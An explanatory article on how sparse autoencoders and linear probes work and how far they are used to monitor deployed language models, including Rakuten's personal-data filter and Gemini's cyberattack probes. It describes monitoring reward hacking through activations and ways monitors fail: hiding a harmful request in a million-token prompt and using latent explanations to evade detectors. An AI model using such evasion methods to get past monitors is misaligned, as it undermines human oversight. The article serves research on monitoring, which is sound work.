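# Adoption of Feature-Level Interpretability Tools in Deployed AI Systems

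## What are feature-level tools, and what counts as adopting one?

Feature-level interpretability tools break the internal activity of a neural network into parts, called features, that people can name, read and change. A feature might stand for text in French or for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers apply these tools mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns a long list of candidate features from the first network's activity, without labels.

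A feature-level tool could in principle monitor a chatbot's traffic for dangerous requests, or change an answer while the model is still producing it. Many papers report experiments with such uses, but experiments fall well short of adoption. How much adoption there is depends heavily on which tools one counts and how much use one requires. Settling either question first requires some explanation of how the tools work.

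### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running list per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this shared list as the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, which is the list of numbers the model first assigns to the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' results. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

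These numbers are usually hard to interpret one at a time. In the residual stream, there is no particular reason to expect individual entries to be meaningful, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the layers around it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Neurons, the units inside a layer, are more promising because each one passes its value through its own nonlinear step, but they are mostly hard to interpret too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

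The leading explanation is superposition. A model has more useful features to represent than it has neurons, but any one passage contains only a few of them. The model can therefore represent each feature as its own direction in activation space, even if the directions overlap, because two overlapping features are rarely active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in tiny networks, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions.

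An even smaller example shows why the trick works. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features that share a single number, each present independently with probability p. The first adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. Reading a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each feature appears in one text out of a hundred, they collide in one out of ten thousand. The thresholds at zero are essential because a purely linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

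A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If two features lie at right angles, one per neuron, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although their directions still don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, using a single on/off neuron and four equally likely features that each predict a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training will favour the neuron that fires for two. Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis, well motivated by toy networks, and any flaws in it also affect SAEs.

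### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes one activation x, turns it into a much longer list z that is almost entirely zeros (the encoder), and then rebuilds the activation from that list (the decoder):

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent has a column in D, which is a direction in the original activation space. The full set of columns is the dictionary. The rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions plus a constant.

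Training adjusts all of these weights, over a very large sample of activations, to make the following as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity (L1) penalty, where λ sets the penalty per unit of latent activity. Neither term measures meaning, so the method relies on the assumption that if many activations are sums of a few features, the sparse description with the lowest loss will use those features.

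A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty affects which latents are used. Suppose the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one, with no constant offset, and the activation to reconstruct is (1.2, 1.6). The first two latents can reconstruct it exactly, with values 1.2 and 1.6, and so can the third alone, with value 2. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the training loss differs only in the penalty. At 0.1 per unit of latent value, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28 for the pair and 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 for the single latent, so training favours the single latent.

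This works only because the encoder has its own weights. Measuring how far the activation extends along each dictionary direction would give 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and all three latents would switch on. The encoder has to learn weights and offsets that keep the first two at zero for this activation but still let them fire for others, using only one multiplication and one threshold. Stronger methods search for the best sparse description step by step. Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs instead, partly because SAEs scale to far more data and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features the model itself cannot use.

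The same example shows a known flaw of the L1 penalty, which is that it shrinks every active latent. Setting the third latent to 1.95 instead of 2 leaves a squared error of only 0.0025 and saves 0.005 in penalty, so the optimum is slightly too small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a design called TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps only the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Another popular design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for a set of SAEs at Alibaba, with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their size. All of these designs fail to reconstruct some part of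 the activation, and anyone who reads only the latents misses that part.

### How a latent gets its name

Training an SAE produces thousands or millions of numbered, unnamed latents. People can inspect a few hundred by hand, but the rest need automatic labelling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline for this, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. They then gave a second language model (Llama 3.1 70B) forty short snippets for each latent, with the active tokens marked, and it described what the snippets had in common. From phrases such as "circle back" and "were forced to retreat", it wrote a label about words for directional movement, often a return. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200.

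A scoring model then tests the label on new snippets. In detection, it uses the label to identify which snippets activate the latent. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each snippet are marked, and the model judges whether the marking is correct. Simulation, an older method that costs more to run, has a language model predict how strongly the latent activates on every token, then correlates those predictions with the real values.

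A latent's label depends heavily on which text snippets are used to write it. When Paulo and colleagues used only the snippets that activated a latent most strongly, the labels were specific but missed much of what the latent did at lower strength. Sampling evenly across the whole activation range sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful. Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B had no simple description in terms of its activating text, but switching it on made the model produce words related to reputation.

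A good score is only limited evidence that a label is right. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well under an earlier method because that method gave too little weight to false alarms. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that scores varied more with choices such as the evaluation text and the random draw of snippets than with the design of the SAE. These problems are a good reason to call an entry in the dictionary a "latent" and to keep "feature" for something whose meaning has survived some testing, though many papers call every latent a feature.

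### From toy models to GPT-4

SAEs for language models date from 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared that September and stressed that the method needs only unlabelled activations and a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. A month later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the Anthropic work, described a latent for the word "God" that raised the odds of "bless", "forbid" and "-zilla" coming next. The neuron that contributed most to this latent had looked like a detector of non-English text.

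Researchers did not yet know whether these methods would work on a large model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and Anthropic later used it in a public demonstration called Golden Gate Claude. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, in which only 7% of the latents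 were dead.

After that the work spread to models that anyone can download. He et al. list Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 for Google's Gemma models, LlamaScope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-Scope for Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and add their own set of SAEs. This shared research infrastructure shows that SAEs are available, but it is little evidence of whether anyone runs one in a product.

### The strict and the loose sense of "feature-level"

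SAE latents are one of several things that people look for inside a model, and talk of "features" can refer to any of them.

| Object | What it is | Where it comes from | Labelled examples needed to find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A built-in unit of the model | The model's own training | No |
| Linear probe's direction | The weights of a simple classifier that detects one property from raw activations | Training on examples with and without the property | Yes |
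| Steering vector | A pattern that someone adds to activations to change behaviour | Often the difference between average activations on two sets of examples | Usually |
| SAE latent | One entry in a large learned dictionary | Training an SAE to rebuild activations | No; the name comes afterwards |

In the strict sense, a feature-level tool relies on a dictionary learned without labels. These tools include SAEs and close relatives such as transcoders, which learn a sparse dictionary that approximates what a layer computes. In the loose sense, any named direction counts, including probes, steering vectors, and neurons once someone has worked out what they respond to.

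The objects overlap in use. An engineer can add the dictionary direction of an SAE latent to the activations, using it as a steering vector, or train a classifier on latents instead of raw activations, which makes an SAE probe. Both count as feature-level in the strict sense because the dictionary was learned first, without labels, even though the classifier later needed labelled examples.

This distinction reflects a difference in what the tools are for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate acting on a concept specified beforehand from discovering one that nobody had thought to specify. Someone who wants to detect requests about nerve agents, and has a few thousand examples, can train a probe on them without building a dictionary. A dictionary is more useful when the question is open, such as which concepts are biasing a model's outputs. Peng and colleagues argue that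 SAEs have done poorly on tasks with known concepts and shown encouraging results in discovery, though they allow that SAEs may yet become competitive on known concepts.

So a company that runs a linear probe on every request has adopted feature-level interpretability in the loose sense but not in the strict one.

### Places of use and degrees of adoption

A developer might use such a tool in four ways. Before release, staff can run it on a finished or nearly finished model to look for problems; they have days or weeks, and can read the results by hand. During training, the tool can influence what the model learns, for example through the choice of training data. In live monitoring, it reads activations while the model serves real users and flags anything that looks wrong. Live steering alters the activations as the model runs, so that users get a different answer. Bricken and colleagues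 listed both monitoring and steering in 2023, when the tool was new, among the things a good decomposition would make possible.

The four places don't all require the same kind of evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from "some decoder can partly read it from the activations" up to "an account in terms of features correctly predicts what happens in new situations". Evidence near the bottom of that scale can be enough for a monitor, provided it reads the property reliably on real traffic. Whether the model uses the property doesn't matter much for monitoring, but it matters a great deal for steering, and readability is poor evidence of use. Even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their input easy to read off. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers found single neurons that detected French text. Switching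 one off raised the model's loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

Adoption itself comes in degrees, and four are worth keeping apart:

1. A published experiment. Researchers show that something works on some model and write it up. Nobody depends on the result.
2. Internal use. A developer's own staff use the tool to investigate a model or decide something about it, as part of their work on that model and not just for a paper.
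3. A trial on production data. The tool runs on real users' requests, stored or live, for a limited time or with no consequences for the users.
4. Routine operation on live traffic. The tool runs day in, day out on requests from users, and what it reports or changes has consequences.

The fourth degree applies only to monitoring and steering. Pre-release checks and changes to training don't run on live traffic, so the highest degree either can reach is internal use. For these two, the question is whether the developer does them for every new model or did them once.

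Borderline cases are common, mostly because so much of the work involves a large commercial model. The clearest is *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a published experiment on a deployed model. Templeton and colleagues studied the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was then in production, but they ran their SAEs on activations they had collected for research. No customer's request went through an SAE as part of the service, so the work doesn't qualify as the third or fourth degree.

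## Can sparse autoencoder features monitor a live system?

One company has reported running customers' messages through an SAE as part of its service. Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce group, offers AI agents to its users, whose messages sometimes contain names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. Rakuten wanted to remove this personal data before the messages reached outside model providers, and worked on this with Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability tools. Nearly all public information about the result comes from Goodfire, mainly from its research post *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which Rakuten employees co-wrote.

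The filter had to read every message, so it had to be fast and cheap to run. Missing a real address was worse than removing a harmless word, so recall, the share of real cases that a detector finds, mattered most. The filter also had to work in English and Japanese and mark individual tokens, so that Rakuten could cut out a phone number and keep the rest of the sentence.

Goodfire could not train the filter on real customers' personal data, so it used messages written by a language model. Real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data, and Goodfire had no access to them while building the filter.

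### From message to decision

An SAE monitor works in six steps. The details here are Goodfire's, except where the Rakuten task didn't need a step.

1. Capture the activations. A language model reads the text, and the monitor copies its residual stream at one layer. Goodfire used layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, and fed it at most 128 tokens at a time.
2. Encode them. The SAE's encoder turns each activation's 4,096 numbers into 32,768 latents. The monitor doesn't use the decoder.
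3. Pool over tokens. A monitor that judges a whole message has to merge the lists for all its tokens into one. Rakuten needed a verdict on each token, so its monitor skips this step.
4. Classify. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, turns the latents into a probability. In the plainest version, logistic regression, each latent has a weight w, and the probability is σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Goodfire got better results from a random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees. It sorts each token into one of five classes: name, address, phone number, email address or none of these.
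5. Apply a threshold. Lowering it catches more real cases and flags more harmless ones.
6. Act. Rakuten removes the flagged words. Another operator might block the message, log it or pass it to a person.

The pooling method determines what kind of signal a monitor can pick up. Suppose a message has five tokens. Latent A has the value 0.3 on all five, and latent B has the value 0.9 on one and zero on the rest. B has the higher maximum (0.9 against 0.3), but A has the higher sum (1.5 against 0.9). Some researchers record only whether the sum exceeds 1, which leaves A on and B off. Taking the maximum suits brief, strong signals and summing suits faint, persistent ones, though sums also grow with the length of the text.

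Rakuten uses Llama 3.1 8B as what Goodfire calls a sidecar, a small model that runs beside the one answering users and reads the same message. The monitor reads only the sidecar's activations, so it gives no information about what the answering model is computing. That is fine for detecting personal data, which a competent model can recognise in the text, and it means Rakuten doesn't need access to the answering model's activations. It would be a poor way to detect deception by the answering model, because the monitor doesn't read the network where the relevant activity would be.

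### How the SAE probe compared

Goodfire compared the SAE probe with probes on the sidecar's raw activations and with attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. It also fine-tuned DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, for the same task. There were three kinds of test data: synthetic messages like those used for training, a mixture that included synthetic messages closer in format to real ones, and real messages from Rakuten. An exact match required a detector to find the precise boundaries of a name or address, while a partial match required at least half of its tokens.

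Goodfire's charts show that the SAE probe had higher recall than every other probe, and that its recall fell considerably less than the raw-activation probe's between synthetic and real messages. DeBERTa, which uses no SAE, tied with the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones, so it was arguably the most accurate detector in the comparison. Goodfire concedes that for some purposes nobody should prefer a probe to a fine-tuned model. But it argues that once a sidecar is running, a new probe needs little training, costs almost nothing extra to run and leaves the existing detectors unchanged.

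The SAE probe is much cheaper than an LLM judge, but the saving comes from reading the message with a small model and owes little to the SAE. The research post notes that a probe on the same sidecar's raw activations saves about as much. It reports that the SAE probe is 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, when either serves as a judge with comparable accuracy. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a customer story about the same project, gives the range as 15 to 500 times.

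The same caution applies to the best-known accuracy figure. When Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data itself, the model got an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are real cases, and is high only if both are high.) This is good evidence that a small model's activations contain information that prompting fails to draw out. But because the comparison is between a trained classifier and an untrained prompt, it doesn't show whether the SAE helped.

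Only the gap between the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe is evidence for SAEs in particular. The SAE probe's better performance surprised Goodfire, because raw-activation probes had done better in most earlier comparisons. SAE probes also generally did better when the team deliberately mislabelled part of the training data, but they had no advantage on English-only data from the training distribution. Their advantage in Japanese is harder to interpret, because that test used a different version of Llama and a slightly different SAE.

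Goodfire offers several possible explanations, including the size of the shift from synthetic to real data and an SAE dictionary that was small relative to the model. Its head of product, Myra Deng, was more guarded in the Latent Space podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. She said probes on raw activations seemed to beat SAE probes in many cases, including ones involving personal data. She attributed the Rakuten result largely to noisy data and said SAEs had shown no such benefit where the data was good.

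### What runs at Rakuten, and what runs elsewhere

The research post states that Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a guardrail for language models. In the Latent Space interview, Deng said that the monitor had gone into service a few months earlier and was checking all of Rakuten's user queries every day. If that is accurate, an SAE probe in the strict sense is in routine operation on live traffic, which is the highest degree of adoption.

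The interview also announced Goodfire's $150 million funding round, which SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) covered on 5 February, so the company had a strong incentive to present the deployment well. Goodfire has not published how many messages the monitor processes, or its rates of misses and false alarms in service. The 44 million in the customer story's title is the number of people in Japan who use Rakuten's services each month, not the number whose messages pass through an SAE.

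Rakuten's own statements are much vaguer. In October 2025 two of its managers described the group's AI safety measures to a panel of Japan's communications ministry. Their slides, *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* (Saito and Hirate, 2025), confirm that Rakuten was implementing guardrails and monitoring and still building up a comprehensive monitoring system. But the passage concerns malicious prompts, such as requests for help with illegal acts, and names no technique or supplier. The best sign that Rakuten agrees with the vendor's account is still that its staff co-wrote the research post.

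No public source confirms that the monitor was still running in October 2026. The most recent statement about it is Deng's, from February. That same month, Goodfire added a notice to its earlier post *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. The notice doesn't settle whether Rakuten's monitor was still running, because Goodfire's customer story describes Rakuten's system as custom-built.

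Only one SAE monitor on live traffic is publicly documented. The closest other candidates are products that vendors offer. Dataiku's *Introducing Kiji Inspector*, for example, describes an SAE tool that reads an AI agent's activations at the exact token where the model commits to using a particular tool. That is a sensible place to look, but a vendor's announcement is weak evidence that any customer runs the product.

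### Catching what a model does

Personal data is visible in the text itself. A monitor would be more valuable if it could detect misbehaviour that the finished text hides. The closest SAE test of this is *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, an ICLR workshop paper by Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026). Unlike Rakuten's monitor, theirs reads the internal activations of the model that writes the answer.

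The team fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Falcon3) using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Each model had one adapter trained on examples of reward hacking and another trained on ordinary instructions. The team trained SAEs with 8,000 latents on the last four layers, compressed the latents into fewer numbers, and trained a logistic regression for each layer to tell the two adapters apart. The regressions give a probability for every token at each layer, and the monitor flags an answer if the average of these probabilities is at least 0.5.

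The test used new adapters, whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples, and took GPT-4o's labels for the answers as the reference. F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, with the lowest and highest both from Llama adapters, at 5% and 50%. This is a respectable result for a monitor that had never seen a mixed adapter, but F1 is a poor guide to how useful the monitor would be. If a share q of an adapter's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags everything scores 2q/(1 + q), or about 0.95 when q is 0.9. Wilhelm and colleagues don't report q or a false positive rate, so it's hard to know how much better their monitor did than one that flags everything.

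The classifier also learned to recognise which adapter was running, and adapters trained on different text may differ in style as well as honesty. The team didn't train the same classifier on raw activations, so the experiment can't show that the SAE contributed anything.

The paper's title describes monitoring during generation, and the per-token probabilities are available while the model is writing. But the team scored a decision based on the average over the complete answer, which can only come at the end. Averaging can also hide a short hack in a long answer. If 10 tokens of a 200-token answer score 0.95 and the other 190 score 0.1, the average is about 0.14, far below the threshold. An early alarm would need a different rule, probably one for each model. When the models reasoned step by step, the signal in Llama was strongest near the start and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards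 the end.

### Do latents cope better with unfamiliar text?

Goodfire's result would matter well beyond Rakuten if SAE latents generally transferred to different data better than raw activations do. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested this with toxic messages in five languages. They used ready-made SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, summed each latent's activations over all the tokens, recorded whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a logistic regression on these yes-or-no values.

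The classifier's F1 score was 15 to 20% lower when it was trained on English and tested on Spanish, Russian or German than when it was trained on the target language. The classifier on SAE latents still scored higher than a probe on raw activations, at 0.85 to 0.90 against 0.80 to 0.85. However, the probe used only the last token's activation, while the SAE classifier used every token, so some of the difference may come from pooling.

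The latents also gave inconsistent results. They reached the highest scores in the transfer tests, but a classifier that used only the 10 to 50 latents that best separated toxic from harmless text did better on average than one that used all of them. The average matters more than the top score for a monitor that has to work every day.

Another experiment in the study is encouraging for sidecars. Gallifant and colleagues used latents from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter version would answer a factual question correctly. The small model's latents worked nearly as well as the large model's own, and sometimes better. Scores fell by about 20% when the team replaced the supporting text with misleading text.

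Detectors of AI-written text show the largest gains on unfamiliar text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind, describes detectors trained on 610,000 documents and tested on held-out documents of the same kind and on a different collection. The SAE detectors take each latent's maximum activation over the document and feed these values to a logistic regression. The SAE versions below use only latents whose labels passed an accuracy test.

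| Detector | F1, familiar text | F1, unfamiliar text | AI texts caught at a 5% false positive rate, unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned as a detector, no SAE | 98.0 | 75.2 | 53.2% |
| The same fine-tuned model, read through SAEs | 96.8 | 75.4 | 49.1% |
| Unmodified Gemma 2 2B, ready-made SAEs | 89.4 | 80.9 | 61.3% |
| Unmodified Gemma 2 2B, SAEs further trained on the task's text | 91.0 | 92.2 | 89.2% |
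| Counts of grammar, punctuation and similar traits | 77.9 | 72.0 | 33.6% |

The increase from 53% to 89% in the last column would matter to anyone using such a detector, although the F1 advantage shrank to about two points on another unfamiliar collection. It's less clear that SAEs caused the improvement. Reading the fine-tuned model through SAEs didn't improve its performance on unfamiliar text, and both of the detectors that did better used Gemma with its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning may have taught the model quirks of the training collection. A linear probe on the raw activations of unmodified Gemma would separate the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

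Goodfire's comparison therefore remains the most direct evidence that latents transfer from synthetic to real data better than raw activations do. It covers one task at one company, and Goodfire ran it as the vendor.

### Can anyone inspect the decision?

The other argument for latents is that a person can see why the monitor flagged something. In a logistic regression, each latent contributes its weight times its value, so the monitor can list the largest contributions next to the latents' labels. A probe on raw activations also has weights, but they apply to entries that mean little individually. This makes latents useful even if they don't improve accuracy. Dugan and colleagues agree with Peng and colleagues that interpretability is the main benefit of such classifiers.

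Every detector they trained to spot AI-written peer reviews scored almost perfectly, which made them suspect that the data contained giveaways. Inspecting the latents revealed some of these. One of the strongest signs of GPT-4o's writing was a double colon after a bold section heading, which appeared in over 54,000 AI-written reviews and 11 human ones. Signs of a human author included sentences beginning with "I" and the word "seems". In the more general collection, the top latents in the detector with ready-made SAEs included HTML code and software licence boilerplate, which are poor reasons to call a text AI-written. The test scores alone would not have revealed these patterns, though someone still has to decide whether a formatting habit is fair evidence.

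Dugan and colleagues tested whether the explanations match what the detector does. They had a Gemini model rewrite documents to remove one labelled pattern at a time, then checked whether the detector's score moved as the latent's importance predicted. The explanations were fairly reliable for peer reviews, a narrow kind of document, with a rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.81 and the score moving in the predicted direction for 89 to 99% of latents. They were quite unreliable for the general collection, where the correlation was 0.36 to 0.62 and the direction was right for only 60 to 81% of latents, compared with about 50% for guessing.

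Explanations can also help people evade the detector. When the Gemini model was told only to make AI-written text sound more human, it evaded the SAE detectors at most 8.7% of the time. With access to the active latents and their labels, and three rounds of revision, it succeeded in 60 to 100% of cases. Dugan and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the explanations leave little out. But a student or reviewer who receives a full explanation of a verdict could also use it as a good guide to avoiding detection next time.

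The reward-hacking monitor could offer the same kind of explanation, because every step after its encoder is linear and its weights can be traced back to individual latents, but Wilhelm and colleagues don't name any of those latents. Goodfire describes the latents behind the deployed Rakuten probe as very interpretable but left those results out of its post. That probe also uses a random forest, whose decisions are harder to trace than a linear model's. This may not matter much for personal data, since anyone can check whether a flagged phone number is really a phone number.

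## How do simpler probes compare, and who runs them in production?

A company with labelled examples can train a probe directly on raw activations, without an SAE, as Goodfire did for comparison in the Rakuten project. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both chose this approach to monitor their flagship models. Because their monitors don't use an SAE, they count as feature-level tools only in the loose sense.

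### Head-to-head tests

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They ran texts from 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences, through Gemma 2 9B. For each SAE probe, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 last-token latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with logistic regression on raw activations and four other standard methods, including a small neural network.

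Anyone who tries enough SAE probes will find one that does well on the test data by chance. To guard against this, the team chose a method for each task before seeing test results, as an engineer would have to. They picked the method with the best score on separate validation data, then recorded its test score. They did this once with only the five standard methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

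That was not very surprising, since a probe with plenty of good data needs little help. The team expected SAEs to be more useful when data was poor, because a ready-made list of concepts leaves less to learn. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and randomly flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions, and repeating the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B didn't change the result.

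They also did worse on unfamiliar text. In eight tasks the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, and logistic regression on raw activations generally held up better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random example with the phrase above a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, which suggests it was closer to a latent for the English expression than for the concept.

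Earlier work may have found an advantage for SAEs partly because it pooled raw activations poorly or not at all. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a 2024 Anthropic experiment that took the maximum of each SAE latent, and of each entry of the raw activations, over all the tokens in a text. This is a reasonable way to pool latents but a poor way to pool raw activations, whose individual entries mean little. In their own comparison with last-token probes, taking each latent's maximum raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probe could also read every token, using learned weights. The toxicity study by Gallifant and colleagues also compared a pooled SAE classifier with a last-token probe.

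Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a task much closer to live monitoring. In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, with test prompts unlike the training ones. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority for now. The decision deserves some weight because Tom Lieberum, who contributed to the post, was also lead author of Gemma Scope, the SAE collection that Kantamneni and colleagues used. But the two negative results aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

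### What the dictionary leaves out

The simplest explanation for these results is that an SAE discards information. Suppose harmful requests produce the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.1) and harmless ones produce (1.2, 1.6, −0.1). An SAE whose encoder ignores the third entry gives both the same latents and reconstructs both as (1.2, 1.6, 0). The squared error is 0.01 out of a total squared length of 4.01, or about 0.25%, so the SAE does very well by the standard of its training. But a classifier that uses only its latents can't tell the two kinds of request apart, however many labels it gets. A probe on the raw activation can separate them by the sign of the third entry.

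Labels make the difference here, because an SAE trains without them and so has no way to learn that this small entry matters more than some larger pattern nobody cares about. In a follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, Kantamneni and Engels suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is. Some of their results fit the explanation, since probes worked better with SAEs that allowed more active latents, and when they kept 128 latents instead of 16. None of this shows that the discarded part of the activation is the cause, though, and Kantamneni and colleagues allow that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only slightly.

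A linear probe also assumes less than an SAE. It needs one concept to be readable along one direction, while an SAE needs the whole activation to be a sum of a few separable features. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview by The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam still defends the first assumption but considers the simple version of the second wrong. SAE latents could in principle have an advantage, because their thresholds let a classifier draw nonlinear boundaries in the original space. A small neural network on raw activations can do that too, and one was among the five rival methods.

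Defenders of SAEs reply that such tests use clean labels and training data that closely resembles the test data. Real deployments rarely have either. Goodfire explains its Rakuten result in much the same way. The complaint is fair for many benchmarks, but it doesn't apply to the two studies above. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately tested noisy labels and text that differed from the training data, and Smith and colleagues chose their task because the test data was unfamiliar.

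SAE probes may still cope better than simpler probes with systematic labeling mistakes, such as those made by a tired annotator or a language model, and with the move from synthetic messages to real customer messages. Tests that flip labels at random or translate a phrase into French don't closely resemble these problems. So far, the evidence that SAE probes handle them better comes from one task at Rakuten.

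SAE latents still make it easier to see what a classifier has learned, though this advantage is also smaller than it first looked. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent separated the two fairly well (AUC 0.82) but responded mostly to punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover a flaw in the data, which was that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When they ran an ordinary raw-activation probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so an engineer could have found the flaw without an SAE. But published SAEs often come with labels for their latents, and a set of latents can reveal separate patterns that a single probe mixes together.

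### Gemini and the million-token prompt

Google DeepMind uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which was done on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard for any monitor to detect because requests to attack a system look much like requests to defend it, and both look like ordinary programming. The probes read Gemini's own activations at one layer near the middle of the model. Rakuten has to run a sidecar to get activations, whereas Gemini has already computed them, so the probe is the only extra computation.

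The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Averaging a probe's scores across all tokens works on short prompts but fails badly on long ones. Suppose a harmful request is 50 tokens long, each scoring 4, and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5, which is above zero, so the probe flags it. In a million-token prompt, the average falls to −0.9998, and the probe misses the request. Gemini accepts prompts of about that length, so an attacker could hide a request inside a large amount of harmless code. When Kramár and colleagues built prompts like this, the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks and an attention probe missed 88%.

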